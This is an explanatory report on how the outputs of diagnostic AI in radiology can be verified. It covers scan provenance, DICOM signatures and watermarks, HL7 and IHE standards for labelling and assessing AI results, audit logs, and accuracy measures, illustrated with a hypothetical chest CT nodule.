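# Verifying the outputs of diagnostic AI: provenance, audit logs, manipulated scans and clinician reliance

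## How a diagnostic AI result is produced and what can be verified about it

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses medical scans or other clinical data and returns a finding that a clinician may act on. The finding may be a mark around a possible tumour, an alert that moves a scan up the reading queue, or a few sentences of a draft report. Most of this software analyses images, and radiology has far more of it than any other specialty.

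Public counts of AI medical devices usually come from a list kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates them. The FDA updated the list on 4 September 2026, according to *CDRH New* (2026), its device centre's log of announcements. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the list, 1,230 of them (76%) in radiology. Yearly authorisations rose from 65 in 2018 to 335 in 2025.

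The FDA describes its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, as incomplete because it finds devices mainly through AI-related terms in public summaries. In these figures, "radiology" means the FDA panel that reviewed the device. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release on a peer-reviewed count with almost the same share, notes that panels do not correspond directly to the specialties that use a device. Not every listed product is diagnostic, either. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reported that 58 of the 211 devices new to the list in July 2025 were general image-processing software, the most common category.

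### One chest CT, from scanner to record

Suppose a 62-year-old man with a persistent cough has a chest CT, a scan that builds cross-sectional images from X-rays, and an AI system marks an 8 mm nodule in his right lung. A nodule is a small rounded spot, usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer. The scan and the mark pass through several systems, often from different vendors, on the way to his health record. *Imaging AI in Practice* (Wiggins, Magudia and Schmidt, 2021) traces such a route for a Radiological Society of North America demonstration that connected 26 products from 16 vendors in a simulated hospital. The patient in the demonstration had a stroke, but a chest CT would take much the same path.

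A diagnostic AI result begins with an order that a doctor enters in the electronic health record. The radiology department's information system turns the order into a specific protocol, and the scanner receives a worklist of patients and examinations. If a technologist selects the wrong patient from that list, the scan carries the wrong name from the first image. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (Sconfienza, 2026) lists duplicated patients, missing indications and the wrong side of the body among the data faults that do the most harm to AI projects.

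The scanner then writes its images in DICOM, the standard format and protocol for storing and sending medical images. A DICOM file holds the pixels and a header of metadata such as the patient's identifier, the date, the body part and the slice thickness. Someone with write access can change either the pixels or the header without changing the other. The files go to the PACS, the hospital system that stores images and delivers them to readers. The PACS also receives scans from other hospitals. According to Sconfienza, these scans and emergency examinations often arrive with incomplete metadata.

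A copy of the study goes from the archive to an AI orchestrator, which is routing software. The orchestrator removes the patient's identity where necessary, sends the images to one or more algorithms, collects the results and attaches them to the right study. A chest CT contains several series of images, and the orchestrator may send the coarse positioning images instead of the diagnostic slices. It may also attach the result to the wrong study, an error the algorithm cannot detect if the patient's identity was removed. Sometimes the result may not come back at all. Unless the viewer displays the status of the run, a radiologist who sees no mark on the scan cannot tell whether the result was negative or the run failed.

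Once the mark arrives, its format determines what users can do with it. In the inventory by Wiggins and colleagues, users can potentially modify measurements and outlines in the archive or the viewer, but a saliency map, a heat map meant to show which parts of an image drove the model's output, is not meant for editing. Measurements may also pass to the reporting software through FHIR, the HL7 standard for exchanging health-record data, and a user may be able to change a value there without seeing the image. The man's 8 mm nodule could become a 6 mm nodule in the report, and a reader could not tell from the final text whether the radiologist had corrected the software or mistyped. Locking the values would be a poor remedy because, as the demonstration's organisers concluded, radiologists must be able to adjust AI results before these become structured data. The signed report then returns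 to the health record.

The fact that scans pass smoothly from order to report proves little about whether they came from the same patient. For the demonstration, the organisers had to combine scans from several real patients into a composite named "Frank N. Study", and the systems processed them all as one man's.

IHE profiles are published specifications of how products should combine standards such as DICOM and FHIR for one task. In 2020 the profiles for AI were still in development. Kämmerer (2026), in *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports*, lists seven profiles for an AI-assisted reporting workflow, including one for the assessment of AI results. Support for a profile does not guarantee that the pipeline works. Sconfienza blames partial implementation and inconsistent configuration for pipelines that are "standards-compliant but functionally broken".

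### Four questions about one finding

An AI result, such as the mark on this man's lung, is a verifiable output if someone other than the vendor can check four things: whether the scan is authentic (it comes from the right patient and nobody has tampered with it), which version of which model ran on it, whether the finding is correct, and what the clinician did with the finding.

Verifying one part of a diagnostic AI result does not verify the others. The scanner may sign the images cryptographically, and the signature may confirm that nobody has altered them, but the model can still mistake a blood vessel for a nodule. The model can also correctly detect a nodule in a scan that the technologist filed under the wrong patient's name. If the radiologist sees the model's mark, agrees with it and dictates only "8 mm nodule", the patient gets the right follow-up, but a year later nobody can tell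 whether the software found the nodule first or whether it ran at all.

A complete record does not guarantee a good decision either. It may show the model version, the time and the click with which a radiologist dismissed a real cancer or accepted a false mark. Accepting a false mark may be due to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, including when it marks nothing, when one's own judgement would have been better.

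A product name may not identify the exact model that produced a result. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA lets a manufacturer specify certain modifications at clearance and make them later without a new submission. About 10% of 2025 clearances included such a plan, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Two hospitals could therefore be running different models under the same product name. Sconfienza proposes a minimum record for each AI result: the tool's name and version, the identifiers of the input image series, the type of output, its confidence or uncertainty, and a log of what the user did with it. This record would help considerably in answering the questions about the model and the clinician. For checking authenticity, it includes only the series identifier, which links a result to a set of images but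 doesn't show that the images are unaltered.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, supplies that missing check. A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If the scanner computes the hash when it creates the man's CT, the hospital can repeat the computation a year later and compare the results. Matching hashes are very strong evidence that the data have not changed. If the hashes differ, something has changed, but the hospital can't tell from them what changed or whether it matters clinically.

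A forger who can replace a scan may also be able to replace its stored hash. To guard against this, the scanner can use a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a digital signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can make it. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed this exact data. It doesn't show that the name in the header was correct when the scan was signed, and a thief who copies the key can sign forged scans that pass the same check.

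If an orchestrator removes the patient's name from a CT file before the model receives it, the scanner's hash of the whole file will no longer match, even though the change was legitimate. The hospital can hash the pixels separately or make a new signed record of every permitted change. DICOM's signature profiles specify which parts of a file a signature must cover.

A hash of the model file identifies its contents exactly, whereas a version label is reliable only if the vendor updates it whenever the model changes. The software that prepares images for the model needs its own record, because a change there can alter the result even if the model stays the same. However, a hash of a file on a server does not prove that the file produced a particular result.

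### Kinds of diagnostic AI

What counts as a correct result depends on the software's job. Triage software changes the order in which radiologists read scans. The FDA's *Product Classification* database describes it as an aid that identifies or prioritises time-sensitive images for review by specified clinicians. Under the triage rule, whose closing text appears in the Federal Register's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), the device works in parallel with the standard of care, which remains the default for all cases. A radiologist should therefore read the man's CT whether or not the software flags it, and the direct harm from a missed flag is a delay in that reading.

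Detection software marks places on an image. Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* gives the examples of breast cancer on mammograms and of lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays. Diagnostic software in the narrow sense characterises a lesion, for instance by estimating how likely it is to be cancer. Some products do both. In September 2026, the FDA published a notice of a petition to exempt all these types, as well as triage software, from premarket notification under certain conditions. Premarket notification is the review that most of them now pass before sale. The notice invites comments and does not grant the request.

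Report-drafting software produces text for a radiologist to edit and sign. Some tools only condense findings the radiologist has already written, adding no new reading of the image. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* lists such summaries among the functions for which the FDA may choose not to enforce its device rules. Software that interprets the image itself is likely to face device oversight. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its report-drafting software had received this designation, which gives a product priority in review but is not permission to market it.

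These tools also differ in breadth. A single-task device answers one fixed question, such as whether a chest CT contains a nodule, and a tester can score each answer as right or wrong. These devices are starting to cover more findings. *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) reports the clearance of one product for nine findings, including bowel perforation and a collapsed lung. Each finding can still have its own error rate.

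A general vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, has a less clearly defined task. A user could ask it about the man's nodule, his liver or the need for a biopsy, and rewording the question might change the answer. According to Mesko, the FDA had authorised no device with generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026. IntuitionLabs mentions a triage clearance that year for software based on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Both statements can be true, since software based on a foundation model may produce a fixed yes-or-no alert without generating text.

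The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights two difficulties that affect verification. The output is non-deterministic, so the same scan and question can produce different text each time. A manufacturer may also build on another developer's foundation model, which then needs monitoring too. To reconstruct an answer, a hospital would have to keep the prompt, settings, exact text and model version, and a reviewer would have to split the answer into individual claims to score it.

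### Measures of accuracy

Three measures describe most of the performance of software that returns only a positive or negative result. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who have a chest CT, 50 have lung cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software positive | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Software negative | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software labels positive, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels negative, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 45 of 140, or 32%, so about two in three positive results are false even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

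The reason is that healthy people greatly outnumber sick ones, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. With prevalence as the share of people who have the disease:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If only 10 of the 1,000 had cancer, the same software would give 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, and the predictive value would fall to about 8%. A drop in specificity from 90% to 88% would then add about 20 false alarms. Sconfienza makes this point about screening, where disease is rare and small changes in specificity create a large burden of further tests. A vendor's accuracy figures from a hospital with many cancers are therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a positive result in a screening programme.

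Measured accuracy also depends on whether a study counts patients or lesions. If the software marks a harmless scar but misses a tumour elsewhere in the lung, the result is a true positive when counted by patient, but a false positive and a false negative when counted by lesion.

All these figures describe groups, so a biopsy or follow-up scans have to establish whether the man's own nodule is cancer. A hospital can check the software against that outcome only if it links the later result to the original mark. Marketing authorisation is even weaker evidence. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 listed devices came through the 510(k) pathway, which rests on substantial equivalence to a device already on the market and usually requires no new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical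 literature and could link only 34 of the cleared devices to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search could have missed trials that did not name their product, but it would have to have missed a great many to account for all the devices without a linked trial.

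## Recording the origin of scans and AI results

A scanner can store a digital signature inside the scan. DICOM introduced its first profiles for doing so in 2001, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (2020), a literature review by Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer. Two of these profiles matter for the man's chest CT. Under the Creator profile, the scanner signs each image when creating it. Under the Authorization profile, a technologist or physician signs an image after approving it.

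### Signatures by a machine and by a person

Creator signatures are optional, and DICOM's *Creator RSA Digital Signature Profile* (2024) allows a product to support them without signing every image. A service or installation engineer typically sets up the private key on the machine, so the signature identifies the scanner rather than the technologist who used it.

A Creator signature must cover the pixels, any overlays, the equipment details, the creation time if the file contains it, and the identifiers of the image, its series and its study. It doesn't have to cover the patient's name and number, though a manufacturer may add them. If the manufacturer leaves them out, somebody could replace the man's name with another patient's and the signature would still pass. The hospital could discover the switch by comparing the file with its own records, because the study identifier would still lead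 back to the man's examination.

An Authorization signature has a stricter rule about the patient's name. DICOM's *Authorization RSA Digital Signature Profile* (2026) requires it to cover every value that the person approving the image can verify, for example because the software displays it. If the patient's name is on the screen, the signature must cover it. Each hospital chooses how the software identifies the signer, such as by a login or a smart card.

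Both kinds of signature sit in the file's header with the signer's certificate, which links a public key to a named person or system. A receiving system checks the signature against the parts of the file it covers, then checks that a trusted certification authority issued the certificate. Without the second check, a forger could alter the scan, sign it with a new key and attach a self-made certificate, and the signature would pass.

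DICOM requires receiving systems to accept signatures made with MD5 and SHA-1, two old hash functions for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. To exploit this, a forger would have to prepare both files before anyone signed one of them, which is hard to do with images fresh from a scanner. DICOM leaves any ban on using these functions for new signatures to local rules, and a hospital buying equipment today has no good reason to allow them.

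A scan filed under the wrong patient's name will still pass all these checks, because a signature shows only that the data haven't changed since signing. An Authorization signature involves a person who might notice the mistake. But it confirms only that the pixels are the ones this person saw, and that person may have approved them without checking that the name on the screen matched the patient on the table.

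### Compression and other legitimate changes

Hospitals often compress scans to save space. Lossless compression lets software recover the exact pixel values, so a signature can still pass if the receiving system first restores the data to the form the scanner signed. Lossy compression permanently discards some detail, which changes the pixel values and makes the signature fail, and this failure looks the same as one caused by tampering.

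When a scan is compressed, the hospital can keep the signed original and store the compressed version as a new file. The new file has its own identifier, a reference to the original and a signature from the system that compressed it. Anyone who doubts the copy can go back to the original. This also works for sharpened images, reconstructions from a different angle and other processed versions, though each processing step adds another system whose key the hospital has to trust.

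Removing a patient's identity can also invalidate a signature. Most ultrasound devices write the patient's name into the image, as Eichelberg and colleagues point out, so software that blanks out the name changes the pixels. Deleting the man's name from his CT's header would leave a minimal Creator signature intact, but replacing the study identifier, as de-identification software commonly does, would break it. An orchestrator that strips identities from scans before sending them to an algorithm should therefore check the scanner's signature first, then sign its own copy. That signature still covers only the file the algorithm receives, not what the software does to prepare the images.

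### How much hospitals use signatures

There appears to be no published count of how many hospitals sign scans or how many scanners can. The available evidence is expert opinion, which is consistently discouraging. In 2020, Eichelberg and colleagues wrote that very few imaging devices could apply signatures. They said hospitals don't ask for signatures because most of their equipment can't use them, and manufacturers don't offer them because hospitals don't ask. Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* quotes the radiologist Benoit Desjardins as saying that most of DICOM's security features were unusable because manufacturers had not implemented them. Support may have improved since then.

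Commercial software can already make digital signatures for DICOM files, and LEADTOOLS's *Working with DICOM Digital Signatures*, a manual for one such programming toolkit, explains how they work. Managing the keys is harder. Every device that signs needs a private key and a certificate, every device that checks signatures needs a list of authorities to trust, and certificates expire and need regular replacement. In 2007, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* reported that the lack of such an infrastructure was hampering signatures. In 2020, Eichelberg and colleagues found no well-accepted standard for renewing certificates automatically across a PACS. The abstract of *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* suggests that new IHE profiles and test tools might be needed.

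A hospital whose old scanners cannot sign images can add a gateway, a small computer that receives images from a scanner, signs them and forwards them to the archive. Eichelberg and colleagues cite one such design. Its weak point is the cable between scanner and gateway, because the gateway would put a valid signature on any image altered on the way.

When signed and unsigned scans circulate together, an attacker can alter a signed scan and delete its signature so that it passes for an unsigned one. Desjardins wants receiving systems to warn users when a signature is missing or can't be verified. This would work well in a hospital that signs every scan, but if only a tenth were signed, the warning would appear on the other nine tenths and radiologists would soon ignore it.

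A signature is also typically trustworthy for only a few years, since computers get faster and certificates expire, while a hospital may want to check a scan much later. Re-signing a large archive is impractical. A trusted outside service can add a signed timestamp to the hash, proving that the hash existed on a given date, but the timestamp's signature expires too and may need a new timestamp later. DICOM permits certified timestamps but does not require them. Eichelberg and colleagues also mention publishing hashes in a blockchain, a shared ledger that is practically impossible to rewrite.

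### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is harder to delete than a signature because it hides information in the pixels, as faint noise that people can barely see but suitable software can detect. A fragile watermark breaks if anyone modifies the image, so it can reveal tampering. A robust watermark survives changes such as lossy compression, so it can still identify where a compressed copy came from but is a poor test of whether the image has been altered.

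Watermarks have serious drawbacks for diagnosis. They degrade the image. Most designs confine them to the background, but software can't reliably separate background from diagnostic content in every type of scan. There is no standard for watermarking, so a hospital would depend on one vendor's method. The receiving hospital also needs a secret key to find the watermark. An attacker who can detect the watermark too can keep modifying the image until the watermark disappears.

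An invisible watermark could still affect an algorithm. Zedan, Mohammed and colleagues tested this in *Nested Attention Network for Robust Medical Image Segmentation Under Digital Watermarking* (2026), using segmentation, the task of outlining a structure such as a nodule. They trained six models on unmarked lung CTs and brain scans, then ran each model on the same test images with and without a watermark. One of their three watermarking methods changed only the lowest bit of selected pixels, shifting each pixel's value by at most one step. The other two altered wavelet coefficients, numbers that describe an image's coarse and fine detail.

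Watermarking had little effect on the outlines. The researchers scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the reference outline by the total area the two covered. Watermarking lowered this score by 0.15% to 0.44% on the brain scans and by 0.19% to 0.29% on the lung CTs, and stronger watermarks lowered it slightly more. In an earlier experiment by the same group on classification, where a model assigns a whole image to a category, watermarking lowered accuracy by at most 0.15%.

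Zedan and colleagues' report that the decreases were not statistically significant adds little reassurance. They ran each model five times with different random seeds. If their test compared those five pairs of results, its p-value could not have fallen below 0.0625, which is above the 0.05 threshold for significance, even if the watermark had reduced accuracy every time. The size of the decrease is better evidence than the test, but an average over many images can hide the loss of a 4 mm nodule, and the researchers leave small lesions, compression and noise to future work. They also cite four studies that found degraded performance, depending on how much the watermark distorted the image.

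The experiment also doesn't settle a concern that Eichelberg and colleagues raise about training. If a cancer centre watermarks its scans and a screening clinic doesn't, a model trained on scans from both could learn to treat the watermark as a sign of cancer. This could not happen in Zedan and colleagues' experiment because they trained their models only on unmarked images.

Signatures are better than watermarks for detecting alterations to diagnostic scans because they leave the image untouched and have a published standard. Watermarks may be worth the effort for tracing copies that leave the hospital.

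### Name and version in the AI result

The mark on the man's scan also needs a record of its origin. An AI system can write its result as a DICOM structured report, which stores findings as coded entries in a tree instead of free text. The standard template for identifying an algorithm has entries for its family (the general type of method), name, version and parameters (the settings for that run). HL7's *DICOM® SR to FHIR Resource Mapping IG*, a draft guide, shows how to copy these four entries into a FHIR record. It has no matching entry for the manufacturer, which has to come from elsewhere.

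The Creator profile covers the content of structured reports, so the AI software could sign its result just as a scanner signs an image. Any later change to "8 mm" or the version number would then invalidate the signature. It is harder for the radiologist to add to the same report, because DICOM signatures suit a document with one author. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* concludes that several readers would likely need a separate report each. For the nodule, the software would produce one signed report and the radiologist another that refers to it. Separate reports would also make it clearer who made each measurement.

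IHE's *AI Results* profile specifies how systems should store, retrieve and display such results. It builds them from a small set of parts:

- a qualitative finding, such as "pneumothorax is present"
- a measurement
- a location
- a segmentation
- a parametric map, for instance a saliency map
- a tracking identifier, which follows one lesion over time
- a reference to a particular image

A viewer that can display these parts can display results from any algorithm that uses them, without new software for each product. The full specification, IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022), includes an example of a lung nodule with its outline and its Lung-RADS category, a grade used in lung cancer screening.

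The IHE profile allows a gateway to encode results on behalf of the AI software. This helps hospitals with older products, but the system that writes the file may then differ from the one that analysed the scan, so the algorithm's name and version have to pass correctly to the gateway. IHE published the 2022 revision for trial implementation, and the profile still has that status.

Software saves many results only as a plain picture, such as a copy of the CT slice with a box drawn around the nodule and "8 mm" printed beside it. A radiologist can read this picture, but other software can't reliably extract the measurement, place the box on the original scan or find every result that version 4.2 of the algorithm produced. The picture's header may name the device that made it, and the version may be printed in a corner, but neither is a coded link between the nodule and the model that found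 it. If the vendor announces a fault in one version, a hospital with structured results can search for the affected patients, while a hospital with only pictures may have to open them one at a time.

### HL7's guide to labelling AI data

After an AI result leaves the imaging systems, it may enter the health record as a FHIR resource, a standard unit of data. One type of resource, the Observation, holds a single finding or measurement. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide to marking resources that AI has produced or changed. Its scope includes algorithms that interpret medical images.

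The first of the guide's two levels requires every resource that AI has influenced to carry the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence Asserted") in a field that all resources share. The rule applies even if AI supplied only one element, such as a diagnosis code, and a further label can mark that element. Software can check the code quickly without knowing what kind of resource it is reading. The code does not show which model ran, how much it contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result.

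The second level records those details in a Provenance resource, which covers when AI was used, on what data, and which people and systems took part. It points to a Device resource that describes the AI system. This level is optional, and HL7 warns that receiving systems should not treat a missing Provenance record as a sign that AI was not involved.

The guide is close to publication as a trial standard. HL7 balloted it in January 2026, with a notice that no official version existed yet. In April, HL7's *Package Versions* (2025), a registry page, listed only two ballot packages from the previous December. By November, a newer build had the version number 1.0.0 and the label "STU 1", meaning the first standard for trial use. That build also has a notice that it "is not an authorized publication", so the label alone does not show that HL7 has published the standard. Vendors should expect details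 to change.

An earlier build of HL7's guide recommended the AIAST label without requiring it, because HL7 thought labels might have adverse effects in some uses. According to its list of changes since the ballot, HL7 has made the label mandatory, added a way to record the certainty of an AI inference and removed a set of experimental codes. It had created those codes because AIAST doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the output. Without them, evidence of human review depends on the Provenance record, which is optional. For anyone trying to verify a diagnosis, this is the guide's biggest weakness, although a hospital or regulator could remove it by making Provenance compulsory for diagnostic results.

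The labels are also only as reliable as the system that applies them. HL7 treats each one as a declaration by the software that produced the data and leaves the detection of undeclared AI out of scope. The guide also defines AI broadly enough to include any computer logic that might affect confidence in the data. If a radiologist dictates "8 mm nodule" after seeing the software's mark, AI has arguably influenced her sentence, which would then need the label. A hospital that reads the rule this way could end up labelling most of its radiology reports, and the label would no longer help anyone decide which ones to check. The guide covers only FHIR so far, so it has no rule for passing the label on in reports sent in HL7 v2, an older message format.

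### The full record for one nodule

The table shows what a complete record of the man's nodule could look like under the guide. The values are invented.

| Resource and field | Entry | Use in a later check |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: value | Nodule, right lung, 8 mm | States the finding |
| Observation: security label | AIAST | Marks the finding as AI-influenced |
| Extension: certainty | 0.87 | Preserves the model's confidence at the time |
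| Provenance: target | The Observation above | Ties the record to this finding |
| Provenance: occurred | 3 March 2026, 09:20 to 11:05 | Places the analysis and review in time |
| Provenance: recorded | 3 March 2026, 11:06 | Reveals records written long afterwards |
| Provenance: policy | Hospital protocol for AI on chest CT | Identifies the rules in force |
| Provenance: activity | Lung nodule detection | Identifies the task |
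| Provenance: reason | AIAST | Lets a search find AI-related records |
| Provenance: agent (author) | The Device below | Identifies the AI system |
| Provenance: agent (verifier) | The radiologist, by name | Identifies who reviewed the finding |
| Provenance: entity (input) | Thin-slice CT series, by identifier | Shows which images the model received |
| Provenance: entity (model card) | Card for version 4.2.1 | Gives intended use and known limits |
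| Provenance: entity (prompt) | None | Would hold the question put to a vision-language model |
| Device: type | Artificial-Intelligence | Separates AI from other devices |
| Device: manufacturer, name, version | Vendor, product, 4.2.1 | Separates two versions of one product |

Several of the faults from the man's route through the hospital would show up in this record. If the orchestrator had sent the coarse positioning images by mistake, the input entry would point to the wrong series. If the vendor had updated the model under a predetermined change control plan, the version would differ from last year's even though the product name was the same.

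The input entry needs a hash of the pixels as well as the identifier, unless the scanner has signed the images. The Provenance record also needs protection, since anyone who can edit it could replace the version number or the radiologist's name. FHIR's basic Provenance resource has an optional field for a digital signature, which would reveal such an edit.

HL7's sample record *Provenance AI Generated Lab Results* lists the time of the event and the time of recording separately, five minutes apart. This makes it easy to spot a record that somebody wrote weeks later, perhaps after a complaint. But HL7's full example puts the AI author and the human verifier in the same record, which has only one entry for when the event occurred. In the table, this entry runs from 09:20 to 11:05, which doesn't show when the radiologist looked at the nodule. A second Provenance record for her review would show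 that time.

A second record would also solve the problem of the 8 mm nodule that becomes 6 mm in the report. If the radiologist overwrites the value, the Observation keeps its AI label but contains a human measurement. It is better to leave the software's Observation unchanged and create a new one for the 6 mm measurement, with the radiologist as author and the AI result as an input. A reader a year later could then see that the software measured 8 mm and the radiologist recorded 6 mm. It would still be unclear whether she remeasured the nodule or mistyped the number, but the image with her measurement line on it would probably show which, if the PACS kept one.

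Even in a complete record, two entries have to be taken on trust. The software reports its own version, and the verifier's name doesn't show how she reviewed the nodule or whether she looked at it at all. Checking these entries requires audit logs and technical proof of which model ran.

### Model cards and training data

The record includes a model card, in which the developer describes the model's intended use, training data, performance and known limits. HL7's guide gives examples in two formats, one from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and one from the Coalition for Health AI, and leaves the choice to the implementer. For the man's nodule, the card might show that the developer tested the model only on thin-slice scans or only on patients without earlier lung surgery. Readers can't tell from the card alone whether the developer described the training data honestly.

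Hashes can let an auditor check part of such a description. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that follows the data from the hospital's database to the released model. Each step, such as removing names, adding labels or training, gets an entry with its settings, and each version of the data, the code and the model gets a hash. An auditor could then confirm that the released model is the one the developer evaluated. The hospital would not have to release its data, because the record contains hashes and summary statistics but no patient notes.

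Imanov and colleagues have so far only demonstrated this on a text model and 498,000 synthetic clinical notes, and they caution that models need validation on real clinical data before use. Scans would pose extra difficulties, such as recording which radiologists drew the outlines the model learned from.

A related document, the software bill of materials, lists the components in a product. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the G7 countries published voluntary guidance on the minimum such a list should contain for an AI system, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CISA, G7 release guidance for AI software ‘ingredients list’* (2026). The list would be a natural place for a vendor to disclose that its reporting tool runs on another company's foundation model.

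US rules have moved the other way. From January 2025, certified health record software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, including what data it learned from and how the developer validated it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). In October 2026, the federal health IT office ended the requirement in a final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The change takes effect on 28 December, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Hospitals can still require vendors to provide this information as a condition of purchase.

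## Audit logs and proof of which model ran

Provenance fields describe where one finding came from. An audit log is a time-ordered record of what a system and its users did. It also covers events that leave no finding, such as a failed run or a mark that a radiologist dismissed. Suppose the man with the 8 mm nodule turns out to have lung cancer a year later, and his March report recommended no follow-up. An investigator would want to know whether the software marked the nodule, whether the radiologist saw the mark, and why the mark never reached the report.

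### Seven entries for one diagnosis

The table shows a log that could answer those questions. The values are invented.

| Time, 3 March 2026 | Event | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 09:20:04 | The orchestrator sends the scan to the model | Series identifier, number of images, hash of the pixels |
| 09:20:07 | The model starts | Hash of the model file, version 4.2.1, version of the preparation software, alert threshold 0.60 |
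| 09:21:32 | The model returns a result | Nodule, right lung, 8 mm, confidence 0.87 |
| 10:58:15 | The radiologist opens the scan | Her user name and workstation |
| 10:59:40 | The viewer displays the mark | Identifier of the mark and of the image on screen |
| 11:01:05 | The radiologist rejects the mark | Her user name, the verdict, a reason if she gives one |
| 11:05:00 | The radiologist signs the report | Exact text of the report and its hash |

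The configuration matters as much as the version. If the hospital had raised the alert threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 to reduce false alarms, the same model would have produced the same confidence of 0.87 for the same scan but displayed no alert. An investigator who knew only the version number might wrongly conclude that the model had missed the nodule.

The time at which the mark appeared shows how long the radiologist could have spent forming her own view without it. Here she had the scan open for 85 seconds before the mark appeared. If it had been there from the start, her agreement with it would have been weaker evidence of an independent reading. The log can show that the viewing software drew the mark on an image she had open, but not that she looked at it.

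The log also has to distinguish rejecting the AI's mark from taking no action. If the viewer records only clicks on a "reject" button, a radiologist who ignores the mark and signs her report leaves the same record as one who never received a mark. Failed runs and negative results need entries for the same reason.

Several systems write these entries, so their clocks have to agree. If the viewer's clock ran two minutes behind the reporting software's, a mark that appeared just after the radiologist signed could be logged as appearing before the signature.

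With all seven entries, the investigator could establish that the software found the nodule and that the radiologist dismissed it at 11:01. The log would not correct the wrong diagnosis, and the man would still have an untreated cancer. But the hospital would know to review how its radiologists handle the software's marks rather than change the model's threshold.

### The IHE audit trail

Hospitals already have a standard way of logging access to patient data, the IHE profile called Audit Trail and Node Authentication (ATNA). It requires two machines to confirm each other's identity by exchanging certificates before either sends patient data. Each machine also sends a message to a central repository when a security-relevant event occurs, such as a login, a search, or someone opening, exporting or deleting a study. The message records the type of event, the time, whether the action succeeded,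 the user, the machine, and the patient or study concerned. The profile also requires machines to synchronise their clocks.

ATNA exists mainly to help a security officer find out who has looked at a patient's data. Its logs would show the investigator which user opened the scan and when, and that the AI server received the man's study at 09:20. But its messages identify the study without including a hash of the pixels, and they don't normally record the model's threshold, its confidence or the radiologist's verdict.

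The audit trail is still valuable because the AI vendor doesn't control it. If the vendor's log records that the software analysed the scan at 09:20, but the central repository shows that the AI server first received the scan at noon, one of the two is wrong and the investigator can examine the discrepancy.

### The reader's verdict on each finding

A newer IHE profile, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), specifies how software should record whether a reader accepted or rejected each AI result. Its two main purposes are to pass on only the clinically relevant results that the written report refers to, and to supply data for statistics such as the number of rejected findings over time.

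The profile defines an AI result as the smallest unit that a reader can assess. This may be a whole file, a finding such as a lung nodule, or one observation about it, such as the nodule's longest diameter. A radiologist could therefore accept the man's nodule but reject its 8 mm measurement. The software stores the status of each result in a DICOM structured report.

Whether a reader can assess the AI's results separately depends on how the software delivers them. In a structured report, the reader can accept or reject individual findings only if they have their own identifiers. If the software delivers a plain picture with three boxes drawn on it, the reader has to accept or reject the whole picture. A parametric map, such as a saliency map, also gets a single verdict, and IHE advises splitting it into several files if its measurements need separate verdicts.

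When the reader's software saves the assessed findings in a new file, the name of the person verifying that file applies to every finding in it, even if someone else observed it earlier. IHE reasons that whoever verifies the file is responsible for its contents. However, this can obscure who assessed a finding earlier. If a trainee accepted the nodule and a senior radiologist verified the file, the investigator would have to check earlier files or the audit trail to identify the trainee.

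The profile allows both people and machines to assess results. In one possible use it describes, an AI system reads the finished radiology report and works out which marks the radiologist accepted. This would save radiologists a lot of clicking, but it would replace a record of what the radiologist decided with a guess. For now, only a human can formally verify a DICOM structured report, because DICOM has no way to name a device as the verifier.

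A rejection doesn't record how serious the error was. The radiologist might reject the mark because the "nodule" is a blood vessel, or because the outline of a real nodule is slightly too wide. IHE lists severity levels as an open question and suggests that they might interest developers, regulators and hospital quality teams but would be of little use to the physicians reading the images. This is a practical obstacle, because those physicians would have to enter the levels.

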